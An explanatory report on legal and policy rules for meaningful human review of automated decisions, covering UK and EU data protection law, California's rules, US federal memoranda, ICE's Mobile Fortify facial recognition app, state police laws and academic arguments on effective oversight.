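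To meet the general test under the ICO's draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the reviewer should assess the decision while the outcome can still change, have the discretion and authority to alter the decision, and consider the data behind it. They also need enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks. This must happen for every decision, so occasional spot checks do not count as meaningful involvement in the decisions left unchecked. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count either. The organisation should keep a record of what the reviewer did.

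The guidance is not final, and the ICO's list of guidance in development gives winter 2026 for the finished version. The new Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September 2026, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). With Parliament's approval, ministers can also make regulations that declare particular kinds of involvement to be meaningful or not, and these could override the regulator's view.

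### The rules in California and for platform workers

California's privacy agency has adopted a similar test for businesses, which must comply from 1 January 2027. Its rules apply to technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing, employment and healthcare. They don't apply if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Otherwise the business must notify people, explain the decision on request and usually let them opt out, although in many cases it can offer an appeal to a human reviewer instead.

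An earlier draft would also have covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, but the agency dropped those words in 2025. A Californian lender could therefore rely heavily on a score and stay outside the rules, provided its staff really analysed the application. Under the *SCHUFA* ruling, that reliance alone might bring the score within Article 22.

The EU's Platform Work Directive largely removes the incentive to add a nominal human, because many of its duties apply to decisions that automated systems "take or support" and so still apply when a person is involved. The directive covers people who work through apps, such as couriers and drivers, and member states had to put it into national law by 2 December 2026. *Human oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (Baldini, 2025) lists it with the GDPR and the AI Act among the EU laws that require human oversight.

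Under the directive, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The platform must employ enough people to oversee its systems, give them the training and authority to override automated decisions, and protect them from dismissal or discipline for doing so. It must evaluate the systems' effects on workers at least every two years, with workers' representatives taking part. Workers can ask for an explanation and a review, and the platform must answer a review request in writing within two weeks. The directive also forbids platforms from processing data on workers' emotional states or private conversations.

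| Rule | What the human has to do | What follows if nobody does it |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Carry out a real assessment, with authority and competence to change the result | Decision prohibited unless an exception applies |
| UK Act, general test | Be meaningfully involved in each decision | Four safeguards apply; stricter limits for special category data |
| UK Act, intelligence services | Have an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the decision | Separate limits on entirely automated decisions apply |
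| California | Interpret and analyse the output and other relevant information, with authority to change the decision | Notice, explanation, and an opt-out or appeal |
| Platform Work Directive | Take every decision to suspend or close an account | Breach of the directive's national rules |

### An officer who approves 200 fraud flags a day

Suppose a benefits officer approves 200 fraud flags a day, and each approval stops a claimant's payments. In a seven-and-a-half-hour day, that leaves two minutes and 15 seconds per case, even without breaks. The officer sees a risk score and a summary of the claim. They can reject any flag but rarely do.

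The hypothetical fraud system described earlier was right about 14% of the people it flagged. At that rate, about 28 of the day's 200 flags would be correct and 172 would concern honest claimants. An officer who caught 80% of the wrong flags and kept 95% of the correct ones would approve about 61 flags. An officer who approves all 200 delays the software's decisions without changing any of them.

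Under the GDPR, the agency would struggle to argue that this is a human decision. It could point to the officer's formal power to reject a flag, but the Amsterdam court would ask what the officer is qualified to judge and whether anyone heard the claimant. The *SCHUFA* ruling supports the same conclusion, because the officer draws strongly on the score. However, that case involved two separate organisations. If the agency both produces the score and acts on it, the gap in protection that worried the Court in *SCHUFA* is smaller, because the claimant can request all the information from one body.

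If Article 22 applies, the agency needs legislation that authorises automated suspensions and sets out safeguards, because someone who depends on the payment could hardly consent freely. A disability benefit system may well use health data, in which case the agency would also have to show a substantial public interest.

Even after thorough training, the officer would probably fail the ICO's criteria too, for not assessing each case. But the suspensions would not necessarily be unlawful under British law. The agency could keep the officer's routine and provide the four safeguards, or it could pay for proper reviews. If checking a claim takes 20 minutes, 200 flags need nine officers instead of one. Admitting that the decisions are automated and providing a good appeal process may therefore be cheaper, but claimants would go without the money until somebody heard their appeal.

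An agency might compromise by reviewing large claims carefully and approving small ones at a glance. The ICO's recruitment case suggests that each decision would count separately, so the decisions on small claims would still be solely automated.

California's rules would not apply, because they bind businesses, not public agencies. A private lender whose employee worked this way would fail California's test, because the employee analysed nothing beyond the output. The Platform Work Directive does not cover benefit claimants either. If the 200 flags concerned couriers' accounts, 200 reflexive clicks would hardly satisfy the directive's requirement that a human take each decision, although it sets no minimum time. The British intelligence services' test is the only one in the table that the officer would clearly pass.

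The number of approvals alone isn't enough to determine whether an officer's review was meaningful. An officer who approved 200 flags in obvious cases, such as claims made in a dead person's name, might have needed only a minute for each. The record should show what the officer looked at, how many flags they rejected and why.

### A meaningful decision can still be wrong

Under these tests, human involvement is meaningful if a person really made the decision, whether or not it was correct. If officers did compare the faces themselves before Alvi Choudhury's arrest, their involvement was probably meaningful, even though they arrested the wrong man.

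One reason to accept this is that accuracy was never the rule's only purpose. *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a lawyer's commentary, connects the article with human dignity and says it protects people from becoming the mere object of a machine's decision. If that is the aim, a claimant is owed someone's attention even when it doesn't improve the result. But a claimant who has lost their income because a system wrongly flagged them will care more about whether the human check catches errors.

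*The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) points out that the Act's four safeguards no longer apply once human involvement becomes meaningful, even if the software still shaped the outcome. Huq looks for a remedy in British public law, which has required ministers and officials to inform themselves properly since the *Tameside* case of the 1970s. In that case, the education secretary had ordered a council to carry out a school reform it had abandoned, without finding out whether the council could manage its alternative. The House of Lords held that he had not taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed.

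Huq argues that an official who relies on AI should ask how reliable the system is, as well as what the facts of the case are. A benefits agency that had never measured how many of its flags were wrong would therefore be open to legal challenge. But courts leave it largely to the authority to decide what to investigate, and intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with what it knew. Paul Craig, an administrative lawyer whom Huq cites, asks whether that standard is too lenient when AI threatens fundamental rights. The duty to investigate also binds only public authorities, so it would not help a job applicant rejected by a company.

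### How the European Data Protection Supervisor would make review work

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) supervises how the EU's own institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) calls oversight meaningful only if it improves the quality of decisions, which is a more demanding definition than the statutory ones. The paper deals with practice more than law and expressly offers no legal interpretation.

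The EDPS sets out four conditions for effective oversight, drawing on research by Sterz and colleagues. Reviewers need a way to intervene, information to judge the output, real freedom to override it, and intentions that fit the job. The benefits officer has a reject button but lacks the information to judge the output, and may lack the freedom to override it.

Poland's employment service shows how staff can have a formal power to override an algorithm but not a meaningful one in practice. From 2014 to 2019, an algorithm sorted job seekers into three groups that determined what help they received, and advisers could change the result. But advisers had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to change it, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes.

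The condition about intentions is harder to enforce. The EDPS describes an experiment by the EU's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI system built to reduce bias, and others from one that was not. They were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and tended to put their company's interests first. Even a reviewer with plenty of time and authority may therefore approve an unfair result because it suits the employer.

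Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the paper proposes that the deployer should treat the system as if it were making the decisions. Deployers would then gain much less from having a human involved in name only, because they would have to prove that their oversight worked before it counted. The proposal would also burden deployers whose staff agree with a system for good reasons.

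One of the practical measures comes from airport security, where software inserts fictional threats into X-ray images of luggage and immediately tells screeners whether they spotted them. The paper accepts reviewing a sample of decisions when there are too many to check, but warns that harm may already have happened by the time of the review and that errors in the other cases can go unnoticed. Sampling can help an agency monitor its system, but under the ICO's draft it does not count as meaningful human involvement in the unsampled decisions.

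A follow-up checklist from the EDPS (2026) adds that oversight should be proportionate to risk, with more formal and fail-safe procedures where processing is likely to threaten people's rights.

### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 of the GDPR in a data law bill, separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI that delayed the AI Act's duties. The new text would set out when organisations may make solely automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. It would keep the three exceptions, but an organisation relying on the contract exception could automate a decision even if a human could have made it.

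Supporters in industry want that last point settled because a lender can't currently be sure that automation is "necessary" for a loan contract when an employee could read the application. This uncertainty may encourage the lender to add a nominal reviewer. Clearer permission to automate could lead more companies to admit that they do so, and to provide the safeguards the law then requires.

EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objects that the proposal would move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The wording could matter in court, because judges usually interpret exceptions to a prohibition narrowly and might read a list of permitted uses more broadly. The campaign group Liberties points to the Dutch welfare scandal as a warning about automated decisions. But the contract clause would change little for benefits agencies, because they would normally rely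 on legislation.

Member states' governments appear reluctant to change Article 22. They began examining the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) in February 2026. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), published in March, found that a Council draft seemed to have removed the proposed change to the article. That draft was a negotiating position, and the Council and the European Parliament must agree on a final text before the law can change.

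## What rules apply to police and agencies in the United States?

The United States has no general federal law on police use of facial recognition. Federal agencies follow a White House memorandum, while state and local police follow state law and their own departments' policies. Members of Congress have introduced facial recognition bills, but Michigan Public (2025) reports that they stalled.

The Constitution applies to all of these bodies. Police need probable cause for an arrest, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that the person committed a crime. In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky ruled that an uncorroborated AI match is not enough for probable cause, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The other rules determine how much more evidence police need and who has to check the match.

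### The White House memorandum

The main rules for federal agencies are in M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies are run. It replaced a Biden-era memorandum and urges agencies to adopt AI faster, but it sets minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI.

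AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. It is still high-impact if a human oversees the decision, and the European Commission takes the same position in its draft guidelines. OMB presumes that certain uses are high-impact, including biometric identification by law enforcement, risk assessments of individuals and the detection of benefit fraud. An agency that disagrees must explain why in writing.

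An agency could argue that a match is only a lead and that the officer's later enquiries are the "principal basis" for an arrest. That argument gets weaker as the agency gives more weight to the match.

For each high-impact use, the agency must:

- test the system before deployment in a way that reflects expected real-world results
- complete an impact assessment, have someone in the agency who did not develop the system review it, and have an official sign to accept the risk
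- monitor the system for poor performance and harm
- train and assess the people who operate it
- provide "suitable" human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable
- offer affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate
- let users and the public give feedback

OMB's provision on human oversight is vague, but its testing duty is stronger than any the EU AI Act expressly places on deployers. An agency that cannot see a vendor's code must test the system another way, such as by submitting queries and observing the results. The agency could also use these tests to measure how often its own reviewers catch the system's errors, although OMB does not require this.

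Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these practices, and they must safely stop any high-impact use that does not comply. Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. That officer can also waive a requirement for a particular system if meeting it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year, and the agency must normally publish a summary. Publication is an important check because the agency that wants to use the system also grants the waiver.

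The memorandum does not cover AI used as part of a national security system, a legal category that includes many military and intelligence systems. Intelligence agencies are also exempt from the minimum practices for their other systems. The memorandum does not create any rights for the public, so someone an agency wrongly detained could not sue merely because the impact assessment was missing.

### How Homeland Security has complied

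The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) includes Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection (CBP). In its inventory for 2025, the department classed 35 law enforcement uses of AI as high-impact, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). It had not yet described its safeguards for some of these uses.

DHS didn't publish an updated AI inventory until July 2026, three months after the deadline. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that DHS had generally filled in the missing sections. An empty entry doesn't prove that a safeguard was absent, but nobody outside the department could tell whether the systems had complied between April and July or should have been switched off.

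Agencies removed the safeguard entries for some systems. CBP decided that an identity app for travellers was not high-impact, gave no reason and deleted the information it had already provided. M-25-21 directs agencies to publish a justification for such decisions, though not necessarily in the inventory. ICE moved its licence plate reader, which had been operational since September 2025, back to pilot status and deleted its safeguard entries too. Calling the plate reader a pilot should not be enough to exempt it, because the exemption depends on the pilot's actual scale and duration.

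The Transportation Security Administration, which screens air passengers, declared an appeal process "not applicable" to one of its high-impact screening tools. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that an error could stop someone from travelling or lead to their detention.

ICE also retired its "Hurricane Score", which since 2019 had rated people from one to five on how likely they were to abscond while their immigration cases were pending. A Brookings Institution researcher guessed that ICE dropped the tool because it hadn't helped as intended, though the deadline may have had some effect.

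The public inventory is also incomplete. DHS kept more than 60 AI uses on an undisclosed internal list, according to a report described in Biometric Update's *ICE biometrics underpin broader surveillance network, report argues*. Another high-impact tool, which translates immigration interviews, was in use for a year before the public inventory listed it as deployed.

### What happens after a Mobile Fortify match

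ICE officers have used the phone app Mobile Fortify since May 2025. An officer points the phone at someone's face, and the app returns biographical information and shows whether the person has an order of removal (Cox, 2026, *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*). If the face matches nobody, the officer can use the phone to capture fingerprints (Immigration Policy Tracking Project, *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*). People cannot refuse to be scanned, and the government keeps the images for 15 years, even if they match no record. ICE had used the app more than 100,000 times, according to one estimate in Wired's *ICE and CBP’s Face-Recognition App Can’t Actually Verify Who People Are*.

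ICE deploys the app, but CBP runs the matching with technology from NEC, which also supplies British police. According to DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* from January 2026, ICE had not tested or evaluated the underlying models. Eight months after launch, ICE listed pre-deployment testing, the impact assessment, operator training, the fail-safe and the appeal process as still in progress. The April deadline had not yet passed, but officers were scanning people before ICE had finished assessing what harm a wrong match could do. In its account of the July update, FedScoop does not say how this entry changed.

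ICE has told lawmakers that a facial recognition match is a "definitive" determination of immigration status and should be trusted over a birth certificate, according to 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*. British police guidance, by contrast, treats a match only as a lead. An officer who follows ICE's position would dismiss the document most likely to show that a match is wrong.

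The same article reports a CBP official's testimony about a woman whom officers detained in Oregon in 2025. The app gave two different names for her, both wrong. The mismatch at least alerted officers to an error, which a single wrong name would not have done.

Large databases make such errors more likely. Suppose a person has a one-in-a-billion chance of falsely matching any one stored photograph. A search of 250 million photographs for someone who isn't among them would return a stranger about 22% of the time. An American who has never travelled abroad is probably less likely than a visa holder to be in border and visa records, so a match for that American is more likely to be wrong.

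EPIC (2025), a privacy group, and two dozen other organisations told DHS that they knew of no other US law enforcement agency that let officers treat a facial recognition match as final. CBP checks identity documents when there is a problem with a match. The groups also asked whether a 2023 DHS directive was still in force. It said that facial recognition used for identification could not be the "sole basis" for enforcement action.

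According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, Wired later reported that DHS had removed its department-wide limits on facial recognition before approving the app. If so, DHS may not have broken its own rule. Internal policies offer little protection because the department that wrote them can also withdraw them.

The main oversight document for Mobile Fortify is a privacy threshold analysis, a short form that officials use to decide whether a system needs a full privacy impact assessment. Officials decided that Mobile Fortify did need one, but that existing assessments for other systems were sufficient. EPIC objects that one of those assessments covers people whom ICE is already investigating or trying to remove, but officers can point the app at anyone they meet.

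DHS told 404 Media that it would not "confirm or deny law enforcement capabilities or methods". In its inventory entry, DHS argues that officers in the field have limited information spread across several systems, and that the app helps them identify people faster. Faster identification could benefit someone with a right to be in the country, if the match is correct and the officer lets them go, but it does not justify ranking the match above other evidence.

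### Extending face scans to local police

ICE also plans to give a related app to local officers it has authorised to enforce immigration law. More than 1,000 agencies could receive it. According to Biometric Update's *ICE plans to give local police facial recognition app for immigration enforcement*, officers would receive a text message with either an instruction not to detain the person for ICE or a reference code for obtaining more information from ICE.

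If the officer receives only the text message, they have no candidate photograph to compare with the person's face and no similarity score to help them spot a doubtful match. The officer could still ask for identification, but only ICE could review the match itself. Nate Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) told Cox that the app would draw police into immigration decisions they have no training to make. Illinois and Chicago have sued DHS over its use of Mobile Fortify, according to Just Futures Law (2026), a legal advocacy group.

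### Warrants, trained reviewers and leads

Fifteen states had some law on police facial recognition at the start of 2025, according to the Royal Examiner. These laws regulate state and local bodies, so they offer little protection against a scan by a federal officer.

The Washington State Legislature's *RCW 43.386.080 Use for surveillance, real-time identification, or persistent tracking* requires police to get a warrant before conducting real-time identification or ongoing surveillance, except in emergencies. A court order is enough if police are only trying to find a missing person or identify a body. London's routine camera deployments would be hard to fit within these limits. New Hampshire adopted a warrant rule for real-time biometric surveillance in 2024, according to the Tenth Amendment Center (2024), which campaigns for limits on federal power.

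Montana and Utah require warrants for most police uses of facial recognition, including searches of existing images, as ID Tech's *States Advance Facial Recognition Laws Amid Absence of U.S. Federal Regulation* (2025) reports. In Montana, police can search if they have probable cause to believe the unknown person in the picture committed a crime, according to Arizmendi's *New Montana Law Bans Warrantless Facial Recognition Surveillance*. Clear footage of a burglary could provide probable cause even if police have no evidence of who the burglar is. Like court authorisation under the EU AI Act, the rule therefore does little to prevent misidentification.

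Washington's 2020 law also requires agencies to ensure "meaningful human review" before they use facial recognition in a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. The law defines this as review or oversight by one or more trained people with authority to alter the decision. One person is therefore enough, whereas the EU AI Act generally requires two to verify a biometric match. The definition doesn't specify what evidence the reviewer must examine, so a trained operator who briefly compared two photographs could arguably satisfy it.

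Other parts of the law make up for some of this. Police may not search with a sketch, which removes one source of bad matches before review (Washington State, 2023). They must also tell criminal defendants in good time that they used the technology, so a defence lawyer can question a match that the reviewer accepted too easily.

Some states treat a facial recognition match as a lead that police must corroborate before arresting someone. In Maine, a match alone does not give police probable cause to arrest or search a person, according to the ACLU of Maine. Maryland's 2024 statute lets a match contribute to probable cause only if police have other, independently obtained evidence, and it bars prosecutors from using the match as evidence at trial. The statute also limits facial recognition searches to serious crimes but does not require a warrant for them.

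A witness who picks the matched person out of a photo lineup may not independently confirm the match. The software chose that person for their resemblance to the suspect, so the witness may be making the same mistake. The ACLU of Maryland told the state police in 2024 that a match followed by such a lineup was not enough for probable cause. Detroit's police can no longer go straight from a match to a witness identification, under rules the city adopted after settling a wrongful arrest case.

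### Which rules have consequences?

Maine's law has the most direct sanctions. According to The Verge Today's *Maine facial recognition ban state law*, people can sue the state if officials unlawfully target them, and officials must delete the results of illegal searches and cannot use them as evidence. Washington's law gives people no comparable right to sue.

| Rule | Main requirement | Consequence of a breach | Who can change it |
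|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-21 | Minimum safeguards for high-impact AI | Agency must stop the use; no rights for the public | White House |
| Washington | Trained human review; warrant for live identification | No right to sue under the facial recognition law | State legislature |
| Maine | Probable cause of a serious crime before a search; match alone not enough for arrest | Right to sue, deletion, exclusion of evidence | State legislature |
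| Maryland | Independent evidence to support a match | Match alone cannot justify a warrant | State legislature |

Many lead-only rules are just department policy, including the one at the Kentucky police department in the November 2026 case. A police chief can relax such a policy without a public vote. A detective who ignores it may face discipline, but to get a legal remedy, the person arrested usually has to show that the police also broke a law, such as the constitutional rule on probable cause.

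The Facial Recognition Act of 2025, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would have taken 15% of a federal policing grant from states and cities that substantially failed to follow its rules. This penalty would have put pressure on governments to comply but would not by itself have compensated anyone.

State legislators kept proposing new limits on facial recognition in 2026. A bill filed with the Illinois General Assembly (2026) would prevent a match from being the sole basis for an arrest or search warrant. Minnesota legislators introduced a complete ban on state and local government use, according to Townhall's *This State's Lawmakers Are Pushing a Bill That Would Ban Facial Recognition* (2026). A narrower Hawaii bill failed. New Mexico enacted a law restricting the sharing of licence plate data, according to the Albuquerque Journal's *Governor signs into law bill restricting sharing of license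 plate camera data*, but the law does not restrict facial recognition.

### Colorado's AI law

Colorado regulates police use of facial recognition separately from its better-known AI Act of 2024. Tech Policy Press' *Status of State Laws on Facial Recognition Surveillance* lists Colorado among seven states with several of the stronger limits on police use of the technology.

The AI Act, as passed, covered systems that make or substantially influence decisions about jobs, loans, housing, insurance, health care and essential government services, among others. Deployers would have had to manage the risks of discrimination, assess each system's impact and offer an appeal with human review where feasible. Policing was not a listed category, so the act was poorly suited to regulating an arrest based on a face match.

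Colorado's legislature postponed the act's start from February to June 2026 while it debated further changes. Employers and other deployers in the state therefore need to check which version is in force before relying on the 2024 text.

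## How much human oversight should deployers keep?

A deployer that meets its legal duties still has to decide how much checking to do. People disagree partly because they want different things from oversight. Some want fewer errors, and some want a person to answer for each decision. Others think no amount of checking makes certain kinds of surveillance acceptable.

### Banning some uses

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, wants governments to stop using facial recognition. *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* (Guariglia, 2025) repeats the group's long-held view that the technology is too dangerous for police to use, even if it is accurate.

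Supporters of a ban argue that the harm occurs when the camera scans a face, before a reviewer has anything to check. A perfect reviewer would have helped the ten people whom London's cameras wrongly flagged in 2024–25, but would not have prevented the scanning of millions whom nobody suspected of anything. Better accuracy does not answer their objection, because a more reliable system is also better at tracking people. Fight for the Future, in *Fight endorses ICE Out of Our Faces Act* (2026), warns of databases that record everyone's identity, movements and affiliations over years.

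The campaign covers the United States and Britain. EPIC's *Face Surveillance & Biometrics* lists a bill against government face surveillance that Senator Ed Markey introduced in September 2026. In Britain, EFF and seven other groups asked Nottinghamshire Police to halt a planned roll-out of live cameras (Collings, 2026, *EFF and Civil Society Groups Call on Nottinghamshire Police*). One of the seven, Big Brother Watch (2026), also objects to a trial of handheld scanners by 100 Metropolitan Police officers, who can scan people without their consent. For private uses, such as unlocking a phone, EFF would require informed opt-in consent rather than a ban.

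A ban would lead to fewer arrests. The Home Office credits the Croydon cameras with 173 arrests in about six months, including people wanted for rape and kidnap. It also cites a 10.5% fall in local crime from the year before, which is weaker evidence because crime can fall for other reasons. A ban on all government use would also stop police from searching for a single burglar's face, which doesn't involve scanning crowds.

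Guariglia replies that police do not keep to narrower rules. He cites a Washington Post investigation that found officers routinely arrested the software's most likely match without investigating first, although their departments called a match only a lead. This is a good reason to distrust limits that an agency sets for itself, but a weaker objection to limits that a court enforces. Measuring error rates will not settle whether scanning a crowd is itself a serious harm, because that is a question of values.

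### A person before every adverse action

Neil Basu, Britain's former head of counter-terrorism policing, supports live facial recognition with "a real police officer making the final decision a human one", as the Home Office quotes him. Canada similarly requires a human to make the final decision when a federal agency's automated system could have a high impact on someone, according to *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021).

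One reason for such a rule is dignity. Someone who may lose their liberty or income deserves the attention of a person who can see what is unusual about their case. Green notes that algorithms follow predetermined rules and cannot adapt to novel circumstances. This is true of a scoring formula but less true of a current language model, which can read a claimant's letter and take it into account. For language models, the argument from dignity has to be that people owe each other this attention, even if a model would detect the same unusual details.

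The rule also helps people contest decisions, since they can put their side to someone who can change the outcome. And it makes somebody responsible for the decision, so a court can ask an officer to justify an arrest, and a police force can discipline an officer who ignored the evidence.

A person can have the final say and still add nothing. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score at sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and those changes bring back the court's worries about errors and bias.

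Blame can also fall on the wrong person. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a plainly incorrect facial recognition match, the companies behind the software blamed the human operators, and the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". Green argues the chief and the companies were more responsible, because they chose to use a poorly tested system in a largely Black city even though it was known to be less accurate on Black faces.

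Defenders of the rule can reply that these failures result from poor preparation, and that a deployer should therefore keep a human making the decision and give that person what they need to make it properly.

### What an effective overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out the four conditions that the European Data Protection Supervisor later drew on. An overseer has to meet all of them:

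- **Causal power:** they can change the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work gives them only a "pseudo-option".
- **Epistemic access:** they know enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose an action that reduces it.
- **Self-control:** they can decide on an action and carry it out. Exhaustion can take this away, and so can work so dull that anyone's mind would wander.
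- **Fitting intentions:** they want to reduce the risk. A hiring manager who must also check the software for unfairness may care more about filling the job.

Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make someone morally responsible for an outcome. The operator of a retrospective search can reject any candidate, but often lacks the knowledge to tell a lookalike from the suspect. If Sterz and colleagues are right, an agency that relies on an officer who lacks the knowledge to judge the output has neither an effective overseer nor someone it can fairly blame.

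Oversight measures can backfire. For example, if reviewers have to file a report whenever they override the system, they may let an output stand because they cannot easily explain their doubts. A deployer could avoid this by asking for reasons whether reviewers accept or reject an output.

Gaube and colleagues turn the conditions into questions about a particular workplace. Is the relevant information available to the overseers, can they notice it, and do they interpret it correctly? Can they act, and would any action work in time? They also distinguish three increasingly demanding goals: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and achieving better results than either the person or the system would alone. A police force might need its operators only to detect errors, in which case it would be unfair to judge them by the third goal.

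The researchers tried a template based on these questions in hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two overseers might each leave the work to the other. The EU's rule that two people must verify a biometric match could create the same risk. The researchers also warn that staff who rely on AI get less practice and may lose the expertise they need to oversee it.

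Neither team measured whether deployers that meet its conditions catch more errors. The conditions are most useful for finding out why a check is failing.

### Matching the amount of review to the risk

The European Data Protection Supervisor recommends oversight in proportion to risk. The case for this is partly that reviewers' time is limited, and partly that review can itself do harm. Ignoring fairness between individuals, reviewing an output does more good than harm if:

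p × c × H > (1 − p) × r × B + k

Here p is the share of outputs that are wrong, c is the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and H is the harm of acting on a wrong output. The reviewer also wrongly rejects a share r of correct outputs, losing a benefit B each time, and k is the burden of the review in staff time and delay.

About 0.5% of London's live alerts were false. If officers judging by eye catch 40% of the false alerts and wrongly dismiss 5% of the true ones, then even ignoring the time it takes, the check is worthwhile only if stopping the wrong person is at least about 25 times as bad as letting a wanted person go. In the hypothetical fraud system described earlier, 86% of the flags were wrong. If reviewers catch 80% of those and wrongly reject 5% of the correct flags, review is worthwhile even if stopping an honest claimant's payments is only about a hundredth as bad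 as missing a fraud.

Reversibility affects H. A conversation started by mistake in the street may be over in two minutes, but a claimant who is evicted after losing their benefits does not get the home back when the agency repays the money.

Some evidence suggests that overseers dislike checking everything. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 test answers, about 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every test, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the system's known weaknesses or concentrating on borderline cases. These were small workshops about people's experience of the work, so they do not show which approach catches the most errors.

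Deployers can use software to help select which cases people review. Sterz and colleagues describe a method called conformal prediction, in which the system returns a set of answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability. If the set has one answer, the system acts on it. If it has several, a person chooses among them. On some tasks, limiting people to the answers in the set made the joint decisions more accurate.

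Under this approach, nobody sees the errors in the system's high-confidence outputs. A deployer can reduce the problem by giving everyone affected a way to appeal and by also reviewing a random sample of those outputs, although the review does not correct errors outside the sample.

### Proving that oversight works before deployment

Green's study is the best-known case against relying on individual reviewers. Green collected 41 policy documents from around the world that required or recommended human oversight of government algorithms, then sorted them by the kind of oversight they called for. The documents were 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about criminal justice risk scores and Allegheny County's child-protection tool.

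| What the policy emphasises | Number | Green's main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting "solely" automated decisions | 20 | Most high-stakes systems already involve a person, and a nominal one may be enough to avoid the rule |
| Preserving human discretion | 14 | People follow wrong advice and often override good advice |
| Requiring "meaningful" human input | 7 | The usual ways of making input meaningful are hard to achieve or do not improve decisions |

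The documents are not a representative sample. Green found them through searches, academic literature and news stories, and chose the risk tools because they were controversial. The counts show which approaches were common among prominent policies, not how common they are worldwide.

Green's argument depends more on the evidence about how people respond to algorithms. In several American jurisdictions, judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, so more people stayed in jail. Judges also tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. In other studies, explanations of an algorithm's output led people to trust it more even when it was wrong, and automation bias persisted after training. Green acknowledges that Allegheny's screeners overrode many faulty scores, but treats this case as an exception.

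Green concludes that oversight policies fail to help and also do harm. They reassure the public about systems that agencies should not use, and they shift blame from the leaders who bought a system to the staff who operate it. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but described it as only a "second opinion" when critics objected.

Green would therefore put the burden of proof on the agency. Before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, the agency would have to justify the choice in writing and show that its staff can oversee the system. Researchers would test the arrangement first with ordinary people, which is quick and cheap, and then with the staff who would do the job. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report, and monitoring would continue after deployment. Green would still prohibit some uses, including police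 facial recognition, however well the tests went.

Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, supports this approach where there is a workable benchmark, but doubts that an agency can prove its reviewers protect fundamental rights. People disagree about what a fair decision is, so a report of test results could create a false impression of certainty. This problem is serious for risk scores but matters less for face matching, where a photograph either shows the right person or does not, and a police force can count how many wrong matches its operators reject.

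Another objection is that waiting for proof leaves the existing process in place, and that process may be worse. Officers without facial recognition still rely on eyewitnesses, who can also pick the wrong person. Green answers that an agency without the algorithm can still reform its decisions in other ways. But a fair test would hold the existing process to the same standard as the algorithm.

### Planning for overseers who fail

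Laux starts from the assumption that some overseers will be incompetent, tired or badly motivated. Democracies already plan for bad officials through elections, courts and the separation of powers, and the sociologist Piotr Sztompka argues that this built-in distrust is what allows citizens to trust their institutions. Laux applies the idea to AI oversight in six principles:

- **Justification:** show that overseers are competent, preferably by testing them.
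- **Periodical mandates:** rotate outside auditors so that they do not grow too close to the companies that pay them.
- **Collective decisions:** have several people decide, so that one careless or corrupt person cannot do it alone.
- **Limited competence of institutions:** stop any one oversight body from gaining too much power.
- **Justiciability and accountability:** let people appeal and go to court.
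- **Transparency:** publish how oversight works and how well overseers perform.

Laux distinguishes "first-degree" overseers, who influence a decision as it is made, from "second-degree" overseers, who review it afterwards. An officer who can dismiss a match is a first-degree overseer, and an auditor is a second-degree one. The auditor needs different skills, such as statistics, and faces different temptations, such as pleasing a client who might hire them again.

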